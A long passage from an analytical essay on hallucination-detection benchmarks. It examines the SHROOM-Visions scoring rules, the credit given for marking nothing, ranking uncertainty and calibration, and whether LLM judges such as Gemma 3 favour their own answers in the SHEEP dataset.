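There is still a good argument for counting marks made by only one annotator. Kasner and colleagues found in a manual review that human annotators overlook errors, so a mark by one person may be a real error that the other two missed. A majority rule would penalise a detector for finding it. But they also rejected more than half of the human marks they checked, and the 2026 rule gives one person's mistaken mark as much weight as a mark made by all three annotators. Both rules also count each annotator's marks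 equally, however careful that annotator was.

Vroom-Vroom's own system missed much of the text that annotators marked. It combined five judges, each a model that can read images, and kept the characters that at least two of them had marked. Ehsan and colleagues grouped about 761,000 characters by the number of judges that had marked them, then counted how many annotators had marked each character. The average rose steadily from 0.11 annotators where no judge had marked the text to 2.07 where all five had. But the group that no judge had marked is so large that it contains about 45 per cent of all the annotators' marks. The system also discarded characters marked by only one judge, so in total it missed about 70 per cent of the annotators' marks. It still led in three languages, which suggests that even strong detectors miss much of the text that counts as hallucinated under the new rule.

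In 2026, the organisers also lowered the threshold for detectors, so that any character with a probability above zero counted as marked. The detector whose probabilities never exceeded 0.09 had an IoU of 0 under the old cutoff of 0.5, but gets 1.00 under the new rule.

A detector with more sensible probabilities can do worse. Suppose it gives a hallucination probability of 0.9 to characters 5–8, 0.6 to 9–12, 0.3 to 13–14 and 0.01 to the rest. Every character now counts as marked because every probability is above zero, and the detector's IoU falls to 0.50. To avoid this, teams had to replace small probabilities with exact zeros.

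IoU scores therefore can't be used to measure progress from 2025 to 2026. In the 20-character example, a detector's score could rise or fall by 0.20 without any change in its marks, depending on whether it marks broadly or narrowly. Even with a common threshold, a fair comparison would need similar numbers of annotators, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who marks the whole sentence.

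### Credit for marking nothing

If neither the annotators nor the detector marked anything in an answer, IoU becomes 0/0, so the scoring program needs a special rule. The overview describes this rule in two ways. In the section with the formulas, items with "empty predictions or references" get a score of 1. In the limitations section, the rule is an exact match, in which both the predictions and the references have to be empty.

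Under the first rule, a detector that never marked anything would get a perfect IoU. The baseline's results show that the scoring program used the second rule. Annotators marked nothing in 186 of the 1,201 English test answers, a proportion of 0.1549, which is also the baseline's score. The two figures also match in the other languages. Kulakov and colleagues ran the official scoring program on their own development data and likewise found that marking nothing scored between 0.21 and 0.36.

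Mu-SHROOM also gave credit on an empty item only if the prediction was empty too, but just 3 per cent or so of its English test answers were empty. The same rule had a much larger effect in SHROOM-Visions, where the share of empty items was 15.5 per cent in English, 16.3 in Italian, 16.8 in French and 25.5 in Chinese.

WINNAR749 seems to have submitted no marks. Its scores matched the baseline's on every measure in every language, although its entry came from a model fine-tuned to give each character a probability. The result resembles HausaNLP's English result in 2025 and contradicts the organisers' statement that all systems beat the baseline.

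Vázquez and colleagues also list a paper by Srinivas Harish on abstention, meaning a detector's decision to mark nothing. Its title is *Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing*. Whether the share is really a half depends on the detector and the dataset. If e is the share of empty items, c the share of those that the detector correctly leaves blank, and h its average IoU on the other answers, then

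IoU = e·c + (1 − e)·h.

The first term is the credit for marking nothing. Abebe and Moslem (2026) give enough detail in *SpanCalib-VLM* to calculate it for their English validation data. Their detector left 91.3 per cent of the clean answers blank and had an IoU of 0.196 on the answers with errors. Its overall IoU was 0.391, which implies that about 27 per cent of the answers were clean. Leaving clean answers blank therefore contributed 0.25 to the overall IoU, nearly two thirds of the score.

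On the official English test set, the same system's IoU was 0.255. Abebe and Moslem attribute the drop to their cutoffs being hard to transfer to new data with varying annotators. But the test set also had a smaller share of answers with no marked hallucinations. If the detector had performed as well as before on each kind of answer, this change alone would have lowered its IoU to about 0.31, which is more than half of the drop.

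Their results for different cutoffs also show what the average hides.

| Cutoff | Clean answers left blank | IoU on answers with errors | Overall IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 85% | 0.217 | 0.390 |
| 0.25 | 91% | 0.196 | 0.391 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 0.065 | 0.317 |

The first two settings have nearly the same overall IoU, but one finds more errors and the other raises fewer false alarms. With a cutoff of 0.50, the detector finds very little but still scores 0.317. Marking nothing would have scored about 0.27 on these answers.

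Empty items account for a smaller share of the leading teams' scores. They contributed at most 0.155 (about a third) of TÜRKSAT's English IoU of 0.487, and at most 0.255 (just under half) of Vroom-Vroom's Chinese IoU of 0.534.

Giving some credit for a correct blank is reasonable, because a detector that flags correct answers would be annoying to use. But an average score doesn't show whether a detector earned it by finding errors or by leaving answers blank. In the English submissions, detectors left 31.8 per cent of answers blank on average, about twice as many as the annotators did. Even if those blanks included every answer without errors, the detectors must have marked nothing in at least about 19 per cent of the answers with errors. In Chinese, the minimum is 27 per cent. Probably only one annotator had marked anything in some of these answers, so the rule that one mark is enough also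 affects how many blanks count as misses. Vázquez and colleagues acknowledge that the official scores don't explicitly capture abstention and suggest adding a separate measure for it.

The baseline also changes how experiments are interpreted. Kulakov and colleagues tested whether their detector used the images. On one English development set, its IoU fell 30 per cent, from 0.422 with the right image to 0.297 without any image. But marking nothing scored 0.213 on these answers, so the detector's advantage over that baseline fell 60 per cent, from 0.209 to 0.084. With the wrong images, the detector marked almost every answer and scored 0.183, below the baseline.

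Corr has the same special rule. When the annotators or the detector gave every character the same value, the program checks only whether they agree about whether the answer contains a hallucination. Marking nothing therefore gives a Corr of 0.15 to 0.26, depending on the language, even though it provides no information about where the errors are. A Corr clearly above zero was a sign that a detector had learned something in Mu-SHROOM, but in SHROOM-Visions it has to be clearly above the share of empty items.

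### Different rankings for different sources

The three sources differ sharply in how much credit they offer for marking nothing.

| Language | Random | Preselected | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| French | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Italian | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Chinese | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Annotators sometimes missed a deliberate error, so the last column isn't zero. All three annotators marked nothing in about 5 of the 400 human-written answers in English and 19 of the 400 in Chinese. Some errors may also have disappeared in translation.

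On the random English answers, four entries had a lower IoU than the baseline that marks nothing (0.296), and the best entry scored 0.444. In Chinese, the best entry scored 0.579, compared with 0.480 for marking nothing. The random answers are the closest of the three sources to ordinary model output, so a detector helps much less on such output than the headline scores suggest.

The human-written answers separate detectors more clearly than the random ones, with English IoU ranging from 0.013 to 0.565. Strong detectors scored higher on the human-written answers, while many weak detectors scored lower because they could no longer gain much by marking nothing.

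The rank of one team, L1cache, varied with the source of the answers. Its detector read only the text, not the image, and had a component for deciding whether an answer was clean. By Corr, it came fifth on the random English answers, with a correlation of 0.436, but 21st on the human-written ones, with a correlation of 0.297.

Most teams moved less than this. Vázquez and colleagues compared the rankings with a Spearman correlation, this time calculated over teams instead of characters. For English Corr, it was 0.80 between the random and human-written answers and 0.91 between the preselected and human-written ones. The lowest correlation was 0.58, between the random and human-written answers for Chinese Corr by type. Almost half of the random Chinese answers were empty, so differences in abstention are a plausible cause, though the sources also differ in other ways.

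The breakdown can also show where teams' explanations of their own results are wrong. Athar, Ahsan and Jung (2026), in *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions*, report that the two models in their system each had an IoU of about 0.51 on 50 development answers, but the combined system had only 0.315 on the English test set. They suggest that the human-written answers, which were absent from the training data, may have contributed to the drop, but their system did best on those answers, with an IoU of 0.394, compared with 0.302 on the random answers and 0.252 on the preselected ones. Their other suggestion, that 50 answers are too few for a reliable estimate, is more convincing.

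### Whether Corr rewards calibration

The official task page, Helsinki-NLP's *Welcome to Shroom-visions*, lists the correlation score as "Confidence Calibration". Spearman correlation uses only the order of the probabilities, so a high score doesn't guarantee calibration, but the two might still occur together in practice.

Besides Corr, Ehsan and colleagues calculated the average distance between each judge's probabilities and the share of annotators who had marked the same characters. Four of their judges were fine-tuned on SHEEP, while the fifth, a version of Gemma 4, was only given six worked examples for each answer. The Gemma judge had the largest distance on all five error types. On inventions, for instance, it was off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.33 to 0.36 for the others. Yet it had the highest Corr of any single judge on three of the five types (inventions, mischaracterisations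 and "other"). For those types, choosing a single judge by Corr would have meant choosing the one with the least accurate probabilities.

The committee of all five judges had the highest Corr on all five types and the smallest distance on four. Ehsan and colleagues explain that each judge could give only three levels of confidence, while their average has more levels and comes closer to the annotators' shares. Averaging several judges can therefore improve both order and calibration, but an improvement in one doesn't show that the other has improved.

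Abebe and Moslem's system raised its correlation by a method that is likely to distort probabilities. They had trained a classifier to reproduce the share of annotators who marked each character. They then combined its probability P with the marks M of a second model, which were either 0 or 1:

score = 0.55·P + 0.45·M.

Suppose the classifier correctly estimates that a third of annotators would mark a character. The combined score is 0.63 if the second model also marked it and 0.18 if it didn't, neither of which is close to a third. But the second model's marks helped put the characters in the right order, and the validation correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.413. Abebe and Moslem call this a gain in calibration. They describe the correlation as Pearson's, which depends on the spacing of the probabilities but stays the same if every probability is halved.

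Athar and colleagues tried to correct their probabilities more directly. The larger of their two models gave 98.8 per cent of the spans it marked a probability of 1, although all three annotators agreed on only 8.1 per cent of the spans in the English training data. The team adjusted the probabilities so that 1, 0.67 and 0.33 would appear about as often as in the training data, but this did not ensure that the right spans got the high values. They cite their Corr of 0.364 as evidence that individual spans were still badly calibrated. They are probably right, but a low Corr shows only that the probabilities were poorly ordered.

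The rule for empty items even penalises good calibration. A cautious detector might give each character in a correct answer a probability of 1 or 2 per cent. Although these values are very close to the annotators' zeros, the program would treat the answer as marked and give it 0 on both IoU and Corr, whereas exact zeros would get 1. Kulakov and colleagues' system estimates whether the answer contains any error and removes all marks if that seems unlikely. This makes sense for the competition, but it discards the small probabilities that a calibrated detector would report.

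### How uncertain the ranking is

Vázquez and colleagues checked the ranking by bootstrapping. They drew answers at random from the test set, with repetition, and re-ranked the teams on each of 25,000 samples. TÜRKSAT, the leading team in English on Corr by type, had an average rank of 2.9, but its 95 per cent interval ran from 1st to 10th. The Chinese results were more stable, and Vroom-Vroom's interval ran from 1st to 7th. The organisers conclude that small differences on the leaderboard don't show that one system is better than another.

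That conclusion is sound, but the intervals appear to be much too wide. The baseline that marks nothing provides a check, because it scores exactly 1 on 186 English answers and 0 on the other 1,015. Drawing 1,201 answers at a time should give its average a 95 per cent interval of about 0.13 to 0.18. The leaderboard lists 0.03 to 0.30 for its Corr and 0.07 to 0.25 for its IoU, which are about the intervals that drawing only 30 and 60 answers would produce. The two intervals should also be identical, since the baseline gets the same score on each answer under both measures.

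If the draws were that small, intervals based on the full English test set would be about a sixth as wide for Corr and Corr by type. TÜRKSAT's score of 0.433 on Corr by type would have a margin of about ±0.02 instead of ±0.14. The team could still easily change places with the second and third teams, which scored 0.425 and 0.417, but it would be very unlikely to fall to tenth, where the score was 0.324.

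Kulakov and colleagues' results support the narrower margin. They bootstrapped the difference in IoU between their detector with and without images, keeping all answers about the same image together. With 202 answers, the margin was about 0.06 in either direction. For a test set of 1,201 answers, a comparable margin would be between 0.02 and 0.03, which is small enough to separate the top of the English ranking from the middle but too large to show which leading team was best.

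## Judges tested on five generators and on human-written errors: the SHEEP experiments

SHEEP records which of its five generators wrote each model-written answer, and three people checked every answer for errors. One of the generators, Gemma 3, also judged all of these answers, and the SHEEP team later compared ten judges from three model families. This makes SHEEP better suited than Mu-SHROOM to testing self-preference, but the published results leave out the figures needed to do so.

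### Misses, false alarms and a neutral judge

Self-preference is a form of leniency, but a lenient judge and a strict one can have the same IoU, as the 20-character example showed, and nearly the same Corr. If three annotators all mark the same 10 characters of a 200-character answer, a judge that marks only 5 of them has an IoU of 0.50 and a Corr of 0.70, while a judge that marks all 10 and 10 others has an IoU of 0.50 and a Corr of 0.69. If a judge had a lower IoU on its own answers than on other answers, it might be overlooking errors there or marking too much.

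The miss rate, the share of human-marked hallucinations that a judge leaves unmarked, shows when a judge marks too little. In the example, it is 50 per cent for the lenient judge and zero for the strict one. It needs to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of correct text that the judge marks, because a judge that marks everything has a miss rate of zero.

A judge may miss more errors in its own answers than in another model's simply because those errors are harder to spot. Checking this requires a second judge that wrote neither set of answers. In the invented example below, models A and B generate answers, A also judges them, and C is a neutral judge.

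| Judge | Misses in A's answers | Misses in B's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| C | 35% | 30% | 5 points |

C also misses more errors in A's answers, so half of A's gap probably reflects how hard those errors are to find. A's self-preference is the rest:

(40 − 30) − (35 − 30) = 5 points.

This is a difference-in-differences estimate. Comparing each judge with itself removes the effect of its general severity, and comparing the two judges removes the effect of how difficult each generator's errors are.

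B can't replace the neutral judge. If B also had a self-preference of 5 points and otherwise behaved like C, it would miss 35 per cent of the errors in both sets. The estimate for A would then be (40 − 30) − (35 − 35) = 10 points, the sum of the two models' self-preferences. All judges also need to assess the same answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) criticises earlier studies for using different sets of generators for different judges, which makes the judges hard to compare.

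An effect of this size is hard to detect. With 200 human-marked errors in each of the four cells, the standard error would be nearly 7 points, which is larger than the effect. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 1,400 errors per cell, or somewhat fewer if the judges tend to miss the same ones.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), LLMs made selections in a storytelling task and then scored them without knowing which model had made each one. Most judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but the gap disappeared after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges. Telling judges that a selection was their own or another model's did change their scores, whether or not the label was true.

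*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies a similar correction to quality scores. Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3 and Sarvam-M answered the same questions, and the judges included relatives of all three. For each question, the paper takes a judge's score for its relative's answer and subtracts that judge's average score for the three answers. It then subtracts the same difference for the human rater, and finally the average of this result across all unrelated judges. The remaining effects ranged from −0.035 to +0.028 standard deviations, and none was distinguishable from zero.

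The human scores cancel out of this result because the calculation subtracts them from the scores of both related and unrelated judges. The null result therefore shows that related judges scored the answers much as other judges did, but both groups could have overrated the same generator. Human labels do affect a comparison of miss rates, because they determine which passages count as errors.

The choice of measure can also affect whether a judge appears to favour its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, Qwen 3.5 122B inflated the scores of its own answers more than any other judge except Gemini Flash. Yet it preferred its own answer in only 30.2 per cent of comparisons, because its answers were so much weaker than the others that the inflation usually wasn't enough to put them first.

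### Gemma 3 as a judge of its own answers

The SHEEP team first used Gemma 3 27B to select answers for annotation. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* also compares Gemma's labels with the annotators' on the random and human-written answers. Gemma received the image, the question and the answer, and replied with a single letter for one of the five error types or "no hallucination". It did not mark spans or give reasons. The team counted a label as correct if at least one of the three annotators had given it.

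| Source of the answers | Gemma's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.543 |
| InternVL3 | 0.532 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.574 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0.485 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.459 |
| Human writers | 0.664 |

Gemma was more accurate on its own answers than on those of three other generators, but less accurate than on LLaVA's. With 1,840 random answers per generator, the gap between its accuracy on LLaVA's answers and on its own is just under two standard errors. The order also varies by language. Gemma was most accurate on its own answers in French, by 0.001, but they ranked third in Italian. It was least accurate on Qwen3-VL's answers in English, French and Italian, but most accurate on them in Chinese, at 0.594.

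These figures neither show self-preference nor rule it out. Accuracy combines three kinds of mistake: missing an error, reporting an error in a correct answer and choosing the wrong error type. The French answer about the grazing black sheep is an example of the third. Its preliminary label in the dataset, apparently Gemma's, is "mischaracterisation", while all three annotators chose "invention". The label counts as wrong even though it correctly indicates that the answer contains an error.

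Counting a label as correct if it matches any one annotator causes a bigger problem. On the random answers, 29.5 per cent of annotator pairs disagreed about whether there was any error. When three people split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the annotators must have split on about 44 per cent of these answers. In the test set, a further 36 per cent or so had no marks. The label "no hallucination" counts as correct in both cases, so a judge that always gave it would be about 80 per cent accurate, while Gemma scored between 46 and 57 per cent.

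The 36 per cent comes from the test set only, but the training data seem similar. *SKstars at SHROOM* reports that 74.7 per cent of the English training answers contained at least one marked span, which leaves 25 per cent without any. The corresponding figure for model-written answers in the English test set is about 23 per cent. (Both are lower than 36 per cent because they include the preselected answers and cover only English.)

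Under this rule, Gemma would probably score higher accuracy on its own answers if it judged them leniently, because changing a label to "no hallucination" makes the label correct more often than not. High accuracy could therefore mean either that Gemma judges its own answers well or that it judges them too leniently.

The human-written answers don't provide a fair comparison either. Annotators marked an error in nearly all of them, so always answering "no hallucination" would be correct only about 35 per cent of the time. Gemma scored 66 per cent, far above that. The SHEEP team found it somewhat surprising that Gemma did better on these answers than on its own, but much of the difference may come from how often "no hallucination" was an acceptable label in each set.

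### Did Gemma miss more of its own errors?

The appendix lists precision and recall for each generator. These appear to be simple averages over the six labels, including "no hallucination", because a recall weighted by how often each label occurs would equal accuracy, and these recalls don't. They are therefore not false-alarm and miss rates, and rare miscounting errors count as much as common inventions. On its own answers, Gemma had higher precision than recall in English (0.69 and 0.40) but lower precision than recall in French (0.44 and 0.53). The English figures might suggest that it was reluctant to report errors, but the French figures don't fit that pattern.

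The main text describes misses and false alarms without giving numbers. Gemma missed many errors in the random answers and raised many false alarms in the preselected ones. The SHEEP team does not break these mistakes down by generator.

The appendix reports that Gemma rated its own answers as less likely to contain hallucinations. This raw gap needs correcting for answer quality. Gemma's answers may have been better, since it has 27 billion parameters and the other four generators have 8 billion each.

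The results of a different detector, called EUQ, help to check this. The appendix gives EUQ's accuracy, precision and recall on the tokens of each generator's random answers, and together these determine what share of the tokens annotators had marked:

share marked = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2·recall + recall/precision).

For Gemma's answers, this is (1 − 0.817)/(1 − 0.460 + 0.230/0.179), or 10 per cent. The same calculation gives 10 per cent for Qwen3-VL, 12 for both InternVL3 and MiniCPM, 25 for LLaVA, and 20 for the human-written answers.

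People therefore also found relatively few errors in Gemma's answers, which makes Gemma's favourable ratings of its own answers weaker evidence of self-preference. But Qwen3-VL's answers had about the same share of marked tokens, and the paper names only Gemma's answers as ones Gemma rated favourably. This difference could come from self-preference or from answer length. Qwen3-VL took about 9 seconds per answer, twice as long as the other 8-billion-parameter generators, so its answers may be longer. A longer answer is more likely to contain at least one error even if the share of wrong tokens is the same.

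Gemma's style is distinctive enough that it could plausibly affect how Gemma judges answers. The SHEEP team trained a simple classifier to identify the source of an answer from short sequences of letters and words. Its F1 for recognising Gemma's answers was 0.86 in English, 0.82 in Chinese, 0.70 in French and 0.60 in Italian. For InternVL3 it was between 0.43 and 0.50. Gemma's prompt didn't name the generator, so any self-preference would have to come from the text itself. The classifier found usable clues in the text, but we don't know whether Gemma responded to them.

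The published training data may be enough for a proper test. If the other records are like the one for the black sheep, they name the generator and include Gemma's label next to the annotators' marks. Researchers could calculate Gemma's miss rate for each generator and then have an unrelated model label the same answers. They would have to exclude the preselected answers, which would underrepresent Gemma's misses because Gemma chose them partly for the errors it had reported. That leaves about 1,550 random answers per generator, of which about 1,000 probably have at least one human mark. With miss rates like those in the invented example, the standard error would be about 3 points, so an effect of 10 points would be clear but one of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

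The human-written answers could replace generator B in such a test, since no judge wrote them. Their labels were still private when the paper appeared, so only the SHEEP team could have run it. These answers are not completely independent of the models, because the team used Qwen3-8B for every translation into or out of Chinese, which covers 600 of the 1,600 human-written answers. People corrected the translations, but some of Qwen's wording probably remains.

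### Ten judges from three families

The SHEEP team wanted to know whether human-written errors could replace model outputs in benchmarks. They compared ten judges: three sizes of Gemma 3, three of InternVL and four of QwenVL. Each judge had an F1 score for each of the four languages, which gave 40 scores for each source of answers. The team calculated the Pearson correlation between the 40 scores on human-written answers and the 40 on each generator's answers.

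| Generator | Judges with the same family name | Correlation with human-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0 | 0.916 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0 | 0.867 |
| Gemma 3 | 3 | 0.796 |
| InternVL3 | 3 | 0.770 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4 | 0.708 |

A high correlation means that judges that do well on human-written answers also tend to do well on the generator's. The SHEEP team took the results as evidence that human-written answers are as good for ranking judges as the answers of any one model. They don't discuss the pattern in the middle column, where the two highest correlations are for the two generators that don't share a name with any judge, and the lowest is for the generator that shares its name with the most judges.

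Self-preference could produce such a pattern. If the four QwenVL judges were unusually lenient towards Qwen3-VL's answers, their F1 on those answers would no longer match their F1 on human-written ones, and the correlation would fall. But it would also fall if the judges were unusually strict, or unusually good at finding a related model's mistakes.

With only five generators, the pattern is also weak evidence that family matters. If family had no effect on the correlations, the two generators with no judge from their own family would still have the two highest correlations one time in ten. Even this figure overstates the evidence, because the comparison with the judges' families was chosen after the results were known.

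The family names are misleading in at least one case. According to its model card, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V 4.5* is built on Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-VL belongs to the same family, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares its smaller models with Qwen3 text models of similar size. MiniCPM is therefore related to four of the judges, the same number as Qwen3-VL, but has the second-highest correlation. Without MiniCPM, the pattern depends on LLaVA alone.

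LLaVA's high correlation may also reflect how common errors are in its answers, since F1 depends on error frequency. Annotators marked about 25 per cent of LLaVA's tokens and 20 per cent of the tokens in human-written answers, compared with 10 to 12 per cent for the other generators. A judge that readily reports errors will do well on both LLaVA's answers and the human-written ones, and less well on answers that are mostly correct. This also fits Qwen3-VL's place at the bottom, but not MiniCPM's lead over InternVL3, because those two had about the same share of marked tokens.

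Inconsistent labels may have lowered Qwen3-VL's correlation further, because they make F1 scores noisier and annotators disagreed most about its answers. But annotators disagreed second most about LLaVA's answers, so inconsistent labels can't explain the whole order.

Some of the differences may be due to chance. If the 40 scores were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from 0.51 to 0.84 for Qwen3-VL, from 0.64 to 0.89 for Gemma and from 0.76 to 0.93 for MiniCPM. The true intervals are probably wider because each judge contributes four scores, one per language.

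Separate miss rates for related and unrelated judges would be much more informative. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), every judge assesses the same generators but none scores its own outputs, so the study can measure only preference for a model's family. The judges in the SHEEP comparison apparently include three of the generators (Gemma 3 27B and the 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL and QwenVL) as well as smaller and larger models from the same families. The comparison could therefore show whether a model judges its own answers differently from how other models in its family judge them.

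The SHROOM-Visions submissions are another possible source. The overview by Vázquez and colleagues lists four teams that built detectors on Qwen3-VL-8B, but it reports results by how the answers were selected, not by generator. Most of these detectors also learned from human labels, which may have reduced any bias in the original model.

All ten judges in the SHEEP comparison were open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. Larger proprietary models, which are often used as judges, may show stronger or weaker self-preference.

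### Recalibrating a detector built on LLaVA

The clearest effect of a match between detector and generator in SHEEP comes from *HalluShift++* (2025), which doesn't use an LLM as a judge. An earlier method for text models looked for hallucinations in measurable shifts between a model's internal layers, and *HalluShift++* extends it to models that also read images.

The SHEEP team adapted this method using LLaVA-NeXT. They fed every answer, whether written by a model or a person, through LLaVA word by word and recorded signals such as the probability it gave each token and how it distributed its attention. A small neural network then used these signals to label each token with an error type or "no hallucination".

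The detector marked far too much text, so the team adjusted the threshold for "no hallucination". They found the best threshold on answers from one source and measured how it changed F1 on every source. The table shows the smallest and largest changes in F1 across the six sources.

| Source used to choose the threshold | Change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Human writers | +0.043 to +0.070 |
| Gemma 3 | +0.040 to +0.069 |
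| InternVL3 | +0.039 to +0.065 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | +0.038 to +0.062 |
| Qwen3-VL | +0.041 to +0.077 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | −0.012 to −0.007 |

Choosing the threshold on LLaVA's answers made the detector slightly worse everywhere, while choosing it on any other source made the detector better everywhere. The SHEEP team suggests this shows how benchmarks built on one model can introduce biases.

A likely explanation is that LLaVA's internal signals differ when it processes its own text. LLaVA generated those answers by choosing words to which it assigned a high probability, so it will tend to assign a high probability even to the wrong words. It will assign low probabilities more often to another model's words. A threshold that suits the signals from LLaVA's own text may therefore be wrong for other text.

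The high share of errors in LLaVA's answers could also have affected the threshold, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The human-written answers had nearly as many marked tokens, and choosing the threshold on them worked well.

This is dependence on one model, not self-preference. The detector would show self-preference if it missed more errors in LLaVA's answers than in comparable answers from other generators. But the LLaVA threshold lowered F1 less on LLaVA's own answers (by 0.007) than on the human-written ones (by 0.012). Thresholds from the other sources improved F1 on LLaVA's answers by 0.041 to 0.047, about as much as on MiniCPM's. A threshold chosen on LLaVA's answers could lower F1 on those same answers because the team chose it to separate hallucinated tokens from correct ones but measured F1 over all six labels.

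The experiment used the internal signals of only one model, so it has no equivalent of the neutral judge C. LLaVA's answers might be a poor source for choosing a threshold whichever model supplies the signals. Repeating the experiment with signals from Qwen3-VL would help separate the two explanations. If the match between detector and generator is the cause, Qwen3-VL's answers should become the poor source and LLaVA's as useful as the others.

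## Self-preference or shared mistakes: studies with human or verified answers

The SHEEP results do not show whether Gemma 3 misses more errors in its own answers than in those of other models. Other researchers have tested judges on their own outputs more directly, using human labels, verified answers or the verdicts of other LLMs as the standard. Most of them studied correctness or general quality, not hallucinated spans, but their results suggest that a judge might miss its own hallucinations either because it favours text that resembles its own or because it has learned the wrong fact that caused the error. In the second case, it would accept the same mistake in any answer.

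### Gemini judging its own hallucinations

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) tested whether rewording a question can make a model hallucinate. Each model answered a question using a passage that contained the evidence, then answered a reworded version using the same passage. On a dataset of passages that contradict common knowledge, one rewording method reduced the share of faithful answers from 86 to 48 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and from 84 to 42 per cent for GPT-5-nano.

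Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite also judged all these answers, including its own. To check its verdicts, two annotators applied the same criteria to 150 randomly chosen examples. The judge's kappas with the annotators were 0.799 and 0.860, and the annotators' kappa with each other was 0.792, so the judge agreed with each annotator at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Sharma and colleagues then compared the judge's performance on two models' outputs, using each annotator's verdicts as the standard.

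| Outputs | Annotator | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's own | 1 | 0.762 | 1.000 | 0.834 |
| Gemini's own | 2 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.885 |
| GPT-5-nano's | 1 | 0.722 | 1.000 | 0.809 |
| GPT-5-nano's | 2 | 0.727 | 1.000 | 0.813 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude the judge shows no self-preference. But similar kappas don't rule it out, because kappa doesn't show whether a judge errs by being too lenient or too strict. The judge missed hallucinations only in its own outputs, and when it flagged a hallucination, it was wrong more often for GPT-5-nano's outputs than for its own. Both differences are in the direction self-preference would produce.

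The numbers are far too small to support that conclusion either. The paper doesn't give the size of the two subsets, but the smallest whole numbers that fit the second annotator's figures are 21 hallucinations in Gemini's outputs, of which the judge missed two, and either 8 or 16 in GPT-5-nano's, of which it missed none. Even with 16, chance alone would put both misses among Gemini's outputs about a third of the time. (The first annotator's kappas would require about 97 examples in each subset, more than 150 in total, so the check may have included extra examples.)

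If the judge really missed 15 per cent of its own hallucinations and 5 per cent of GPT-5-nano's, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 10 points with samples of 21 and 16 hallucinations, about as large as the difference itself. A bias of this size would still matter, because missing a tenth of Gemini's hallucinations would be enough to create its six-point lead over GPT-5-nano on the reworded questions.

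The way the examples were produced may also partly explain the perfect or near-perfect recall. For proprietary models, the search for effective rewordings used the judge's own scores, so it favoured answers that the judge scored as hallucinated and was less likely to end on hallucinations that the judge missed. Gemma's preselection in SHEEP similarly favoured errors that Gemma had reported.

### A panel of LLMs in place of people

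*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for self-preference in a simpler task. Models answered 4,193 questions about given passages, and LLM judges decided whether each answer matched the reference answer. For four of the answering models, the study counted how often a model accepted its own answer when the six other judges rejected it. The table gives these cases as a percentage of the answers that did not match the reference word for word.

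| Answering model | All six reject | At least five reject | At least four reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.77 | 12.04 | 14.77 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.63 | 2.06 | 4.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.62 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

Ho and colleagues report no evidence of self-preference, although they describe the result for Llama 3.1 8B as a relatively small bias.

A unanimous panel is a weaker standard than human labels because it misses many of the wrong answers that a model accepts from itself. If each of the six other judges independently has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer, all six will reject it only 53 per cent of the time, so the count would leave out nearly half of these answers. It would leave out more if the judges tend to make the same mistakes as the model, which is likely for Llama 3.1 8B because its panel includes two other Llama models.

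The panel can also be wrong as a group. One question asked which profession two people shared, and the reference answer was "actor". A model listed five professions, including actor and singer. The human annotator rejected this answer, but Qwen 2.5 72B accepted it. On questions about jobs, this judge's correlation with human verdicts was only 0.35, compared with an average of 0.85 over the eight answering models. If several judges are too generous with such answers, a model that accepts its own won't stand out from the panel.

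The 5.77 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B could also reflect poor judgement in general, since Ho and colleagues don't report how often it was the only judge to accept another model's answer. They could have used their human labels for 1,288 answers to compare Llama's miss rates on its own and other models' answers, but they used them only to measure the judges' overall accuracy.

The judges also saw the reference answer, which Ho and colleagues think left little room for bias. Comparing two short answers is much easier than checking a long text against a source, so a low rate here doesn't imply a low rate in hallucination detection.

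### How shared mistakes mimic self-preference

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) show that a judge can overrate its own answers and those of related models without favouring them. They analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

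Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. A judge from another company is therefore not necessarily neutral.

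Kim and colleagues then used the answers of one model, the "judge", as the answer key for grading the others. This overestimated the accuracy of most models that were less accurate than the judge, especially those related to it, and underestimated the accuracy of better ones. Favouritism can't explain this, because the judge only answered the questions and was never shown which model had written the other answers.

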